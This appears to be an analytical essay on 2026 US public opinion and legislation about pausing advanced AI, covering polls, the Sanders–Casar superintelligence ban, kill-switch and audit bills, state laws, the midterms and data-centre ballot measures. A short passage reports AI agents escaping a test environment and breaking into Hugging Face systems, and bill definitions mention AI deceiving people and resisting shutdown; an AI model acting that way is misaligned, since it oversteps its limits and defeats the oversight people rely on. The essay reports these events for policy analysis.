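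The highest figure for a ban, 68%, comes from a poll of voters reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (10 September 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but they did not unveil the bill until 23 September. Respondents were therefore supporting the idea of the bill before opponents had a text to criticize. Their answers are compatible with the CBS result, since the plan would not stop all AI.

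Poll questions that mention a trade-off are a better test of how firm opinion is. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours who wants AI development slowed, cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. This is stronger evidence of firm opinion than a general complaint about speed. However, "slower development" is still an abstract downside, and people might answer differently if it meant losing a job or a medical treatment.

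People also doubted that politicians would act well. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans on the issue. Another 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

Almost all this evidence is American. NDTV (2026), an Indian broadcaster, lists the Vatican and the United Nations among those calling for a slowdown, and the survey for the Swiss citizens' assembly found little trust in technology companies. Neither source shows whether most people outside the United States want a ban or a pause.

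### Did the summer's incidents change opinion?

In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). These events could easily have caused the concern that pollsters recorded in September.

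Much of the public's concern about AI predates the July 2026 attack. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll wanted superintelligence delayed. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Concern about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Fear of runaway agents is unlikely to explain that rise.

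Later polls on local data centres do not show a clear jump either. Two August surveys found 65% and 75% opposed, and an exit poll in November found 76%. Pollsters used different questions and samples, so the attack may have had an effect too small to see in these figures. To measure it, a pollster would have had to ask the same question, ideally of the same people, just before July and again afterwards.

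The incidents had a more visible effect on politicians. Soon after the attack, a Democrat and a Republican in the House worked on a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Wiblin thinks the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He may be right, but bills on advanced AI and on data centres had already appeared in June.

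Alarm can also spread to events that AI did not cause. In mid-November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, and added to worries about AI. The Trump administration said the failures were unconnected and investigators had found no cyberattack.

### A ban that needs a definition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

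According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the bill's pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold is ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the bill would allow larger training runs.

Accounts of what the bill would ban differ considerably:

- The Los Angeles Times describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
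- Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions.
- The law firm Crowell & Moring, in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), defines superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down.

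The lawyers' list looks more like the precursors Roll Call described than a definition of superintelligence, so the accounts may be describing different parts of the bill. If any one of the listed abilities were enough, the ban could cover systems that companies already have, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already entered a secured system and METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster research to AI. The ban would cover far fewer systems if it required all of the abilities. Voters who told pollsters that superintelligence should be illegal may never have considered which of these laws they were supporting.

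Even people who worry about superintelligence disagreed about whether the bill was the right way to ban it. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

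### Narrower bills

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would permit advanced AI on the condition that companies report incidents, allow independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power would extend to internal use, it would cover dangers that arise before release, as in the Hugging Face attack.

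By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times that of the Sanders–Casar bill, so it would cover fewer models.

Other proposals focus on stopping a system in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems and would let federal officials intervene. Bill Gates objected that AI agents could not yet seize computers and resist a shutdown, and preferred mandatory monitoring. His objection is partly about timing, since a shutdown mechanism is most useful if engineers build it before anyone needs it. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill by the Republican John Kennedy.

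These narrower bills need much less public agreement than a permanent ban does. People can want accident reports and a working off switch whether they hope for superintelligence or fear it. The bills would leave open whether anyone should build superintelligence, but they would make companies provide evidence that a later Congress could use to decide.

### States and voluntary promises

States had begun to write their own AI rules, sometimes over White House objections. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and given whistleblowers the right to sue. On 12 February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called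 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state senate.

In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning in a conservative state, although voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

In September, California's governor ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Because major developers are based in the state, its rules could affect models that people use everywhere.

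Federal law could override some of these efforts. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which were the core of Fiefia's bill. Companies prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, and a strong national rule might justify the restriction. But if Congress passed a weak rule, states could not strengthen it. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

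The White House preferred promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Like the American voluntary moratorium on food from cloned animals, the accord depends on goodwill. But the AI companies have far more to gain from breaking their promises than cattle breeders had.

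### President Trump's case against slowing down

Trump argues that AI is a race whose winner gains an advantage over every other country. At a September event with technology executives, he said the choice was to have "a winner" or "a loser" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). On this view, if the United States held back, powerful AI would still be built, but China would build it first.

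Trump also argues that AI makes the country rich. Data centre construction has produced a large share of American growth in his second term, and he warned critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and said that only China was happy about it, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

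The economic argument is serious. After the November elections made regulation more likely, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% in a day and the chip maker Nvidia lost 9.3%. Many Americans have savings in such companies. The fall also illustrates Collingridge's power problem, since so much wealth now depends on AI that investors can lose money when rules merely become more likely.

Trump's claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot" weakens his argument about China, because a larger lead makes a short delay less harmful. Supporters of a slowdown also worry that the winner of the race could not control what it had built, in which case winning would not help. Trump's strongest point is that a pause in America alone would not bind China, and many supporters of a pause accept this. Sanders wants an agreement with China, and his bill would direct the new department to help seek one.

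Trump's claim to be a guardrail himself has some basis, since his administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. A president can act faster than Congress, but a safeguard that depends on one person's judgement can change with his mood and lasts only until his term ends.

### The November midterms

On 3 November Americans voted in the midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). PBS News reports that candidates who had campaigned against data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans (*Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

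In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56%, but describes the question as covering "AI and data centers". If the question did cover both, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of human extinction.

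Other evidence suggests that AI was an important issue but not the main one. CBS's exit poll found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy. Before the vote, people in Wisconsin strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living and immigration.

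Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by then to have lost had records favourable to AI. Most of the Republicans who kept their seats may have had similar records, so this figure, on its own, is not strong evidence that voters punished the losers for theirs.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August provides better evidence. People who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics (The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). But some people may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them.

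### Counting the data-centre votes

Local voters also decided directly on data centres. Reports give different totals, mainly because they counted at different times or covered different periods. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the complete count for 3 November, while The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) used early returns. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm, and Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites the election database Ballotpedia.

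| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | Measures on 3 November, after all counts finished | 40 of 41 went in favour of limits |
| The New Republic | Measures on 3 November, from early returns | At least 33 of 41 |
| FOX 2 Detroit | Restrictive measures approved in November | 44 |
| Chen | All measures in 2026, as of 4 November | 46 of the 47 decided so far |

Some later reports repeated the early figure of 33 as if it were final. Trackers also classify measures differently. Ballotpedia (2026) counts a vote as favouring limits if voters approve a restriction or reject a measure that would have helped developers. By 11 August it had recorded four local votes, all favouring limits.

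The result was lopsided by any count, and developers won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. But these communities were not a random sample of the country, because such measures reach the ballot mostly where people are already arguing about data centres. More than half of the 41 were in Ohio.

Many of the data center measures that headlines called bans only capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for 180 days. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) notes that others required public hearings. At least six places did vote for outright bans. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Such local rules are binding, unlike the White House accord, and some may last longer than a federal rule.

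### Why a vote on a data centre is not a vote on superintelligence

Most people who oppose a data centre give reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In the August survey, opponents who were asked to explain their view in their own words most often cited harm to the environment (28%), followed by noise and other effects on daily life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%), and higher utility costs (10%). Many opponents might accept a silent data centre that used little water and whose operator paid for its power, whatever model it trained.

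Conversely, someone who fears superintelligence might welcome a data centre for the local taxes it would pay, knowing that the company would otherwise build it in the next county and that a town's power over where a building goes doesn't extend to what happens on computers elsewhere.

Opinions on data centres and on AI are still connected. CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose local data centres, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. For many people, a data centre is the only part of the AI industry they can see and vote on. Lawmakers have instead divided by party over data centres. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on AI safety and regulation.

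If enough places refuse data centres, AI development could also slow. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, and its new governor has promised a moratorium. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the lender OakNorth in India, told NDTV that centres already under construction should be enough to support new models through 2028, and that he saw a greater risk to later projects. If he is right, the restrictions would slow AI too late to address concerns about the next two years, and most voters did not have slowing AI in mind.

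### What the veto means for the new Congress

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If the president then vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

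If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The Senate reached a majority that large on a narrower issue on 9 November, when it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. That vote was only procedural, and a ban on superintelligence would probably attract far less support.

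Congress could still act without overriding a veto. Wiblin suggests passing popular measures, such as whistleblower protections, and adding AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Committees could also require company staff to testify under oath about unpublished safety tests. Hearings would not directly restrain anyone, but they could reveal information that companies now keep private. Trump might also change his mind, though his opponents cannot rely on it. Sanders told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day".

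Democrats have not yet agreed on their own plan. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to keep their powers. States may therefore act first, especially since Democrats now hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but the next day Amazon announced Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and modify. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

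### AI and the four tests

The evidence could mean either that the public has made up its mind about AI and institutions are holding it back, or that people are uneasy about AI but have not agreed on what to do about it.

| Test | A public ahead of its institutions | Broad unease without an agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Majorities in both parties say AI is developing too fast, and about eight in ten adults want it kept under human control | Most people also want to stay ahead of China, and few have considered how a law should define superintelligence |
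| Binding rule | Bills have sponsors from both parties, but the president opposes binding limits | Supporters of regulation disagree about whether to ban, pause or audit |
| Compliance | Some companies have already asked for rules and promised to admit evaluators | No federal limits exist to obey, and breaking the voluntary accord brings no penalty |
| Durability | Much of the concern predates the summer's incidents | Support might shrink if rules hurt savings or jobs, or as more people depend on AI |

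AI fails the second test in the United States on either reading, so nobody can yet judge compliance or durability. The readings differ mainly on agreement. The first reading fits audits, incident reports and a working way to shut systems down fairly well, because these measures have support in both parties and serve the human control that most people want. The second reading is a better fit for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A majority may well like the idea, but the main evidence is a poll taken before the bill came out, and people who want to slow AI also want America to win.

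The new Congress could provide better evidence. If it passes a bill on audits and incident reports and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle will clearly be the president. If Democrats and sympathetic Republicans cannot agree on such a bill even with majorities in both houses, the more likely obstacle is the lack of an agreed answer.
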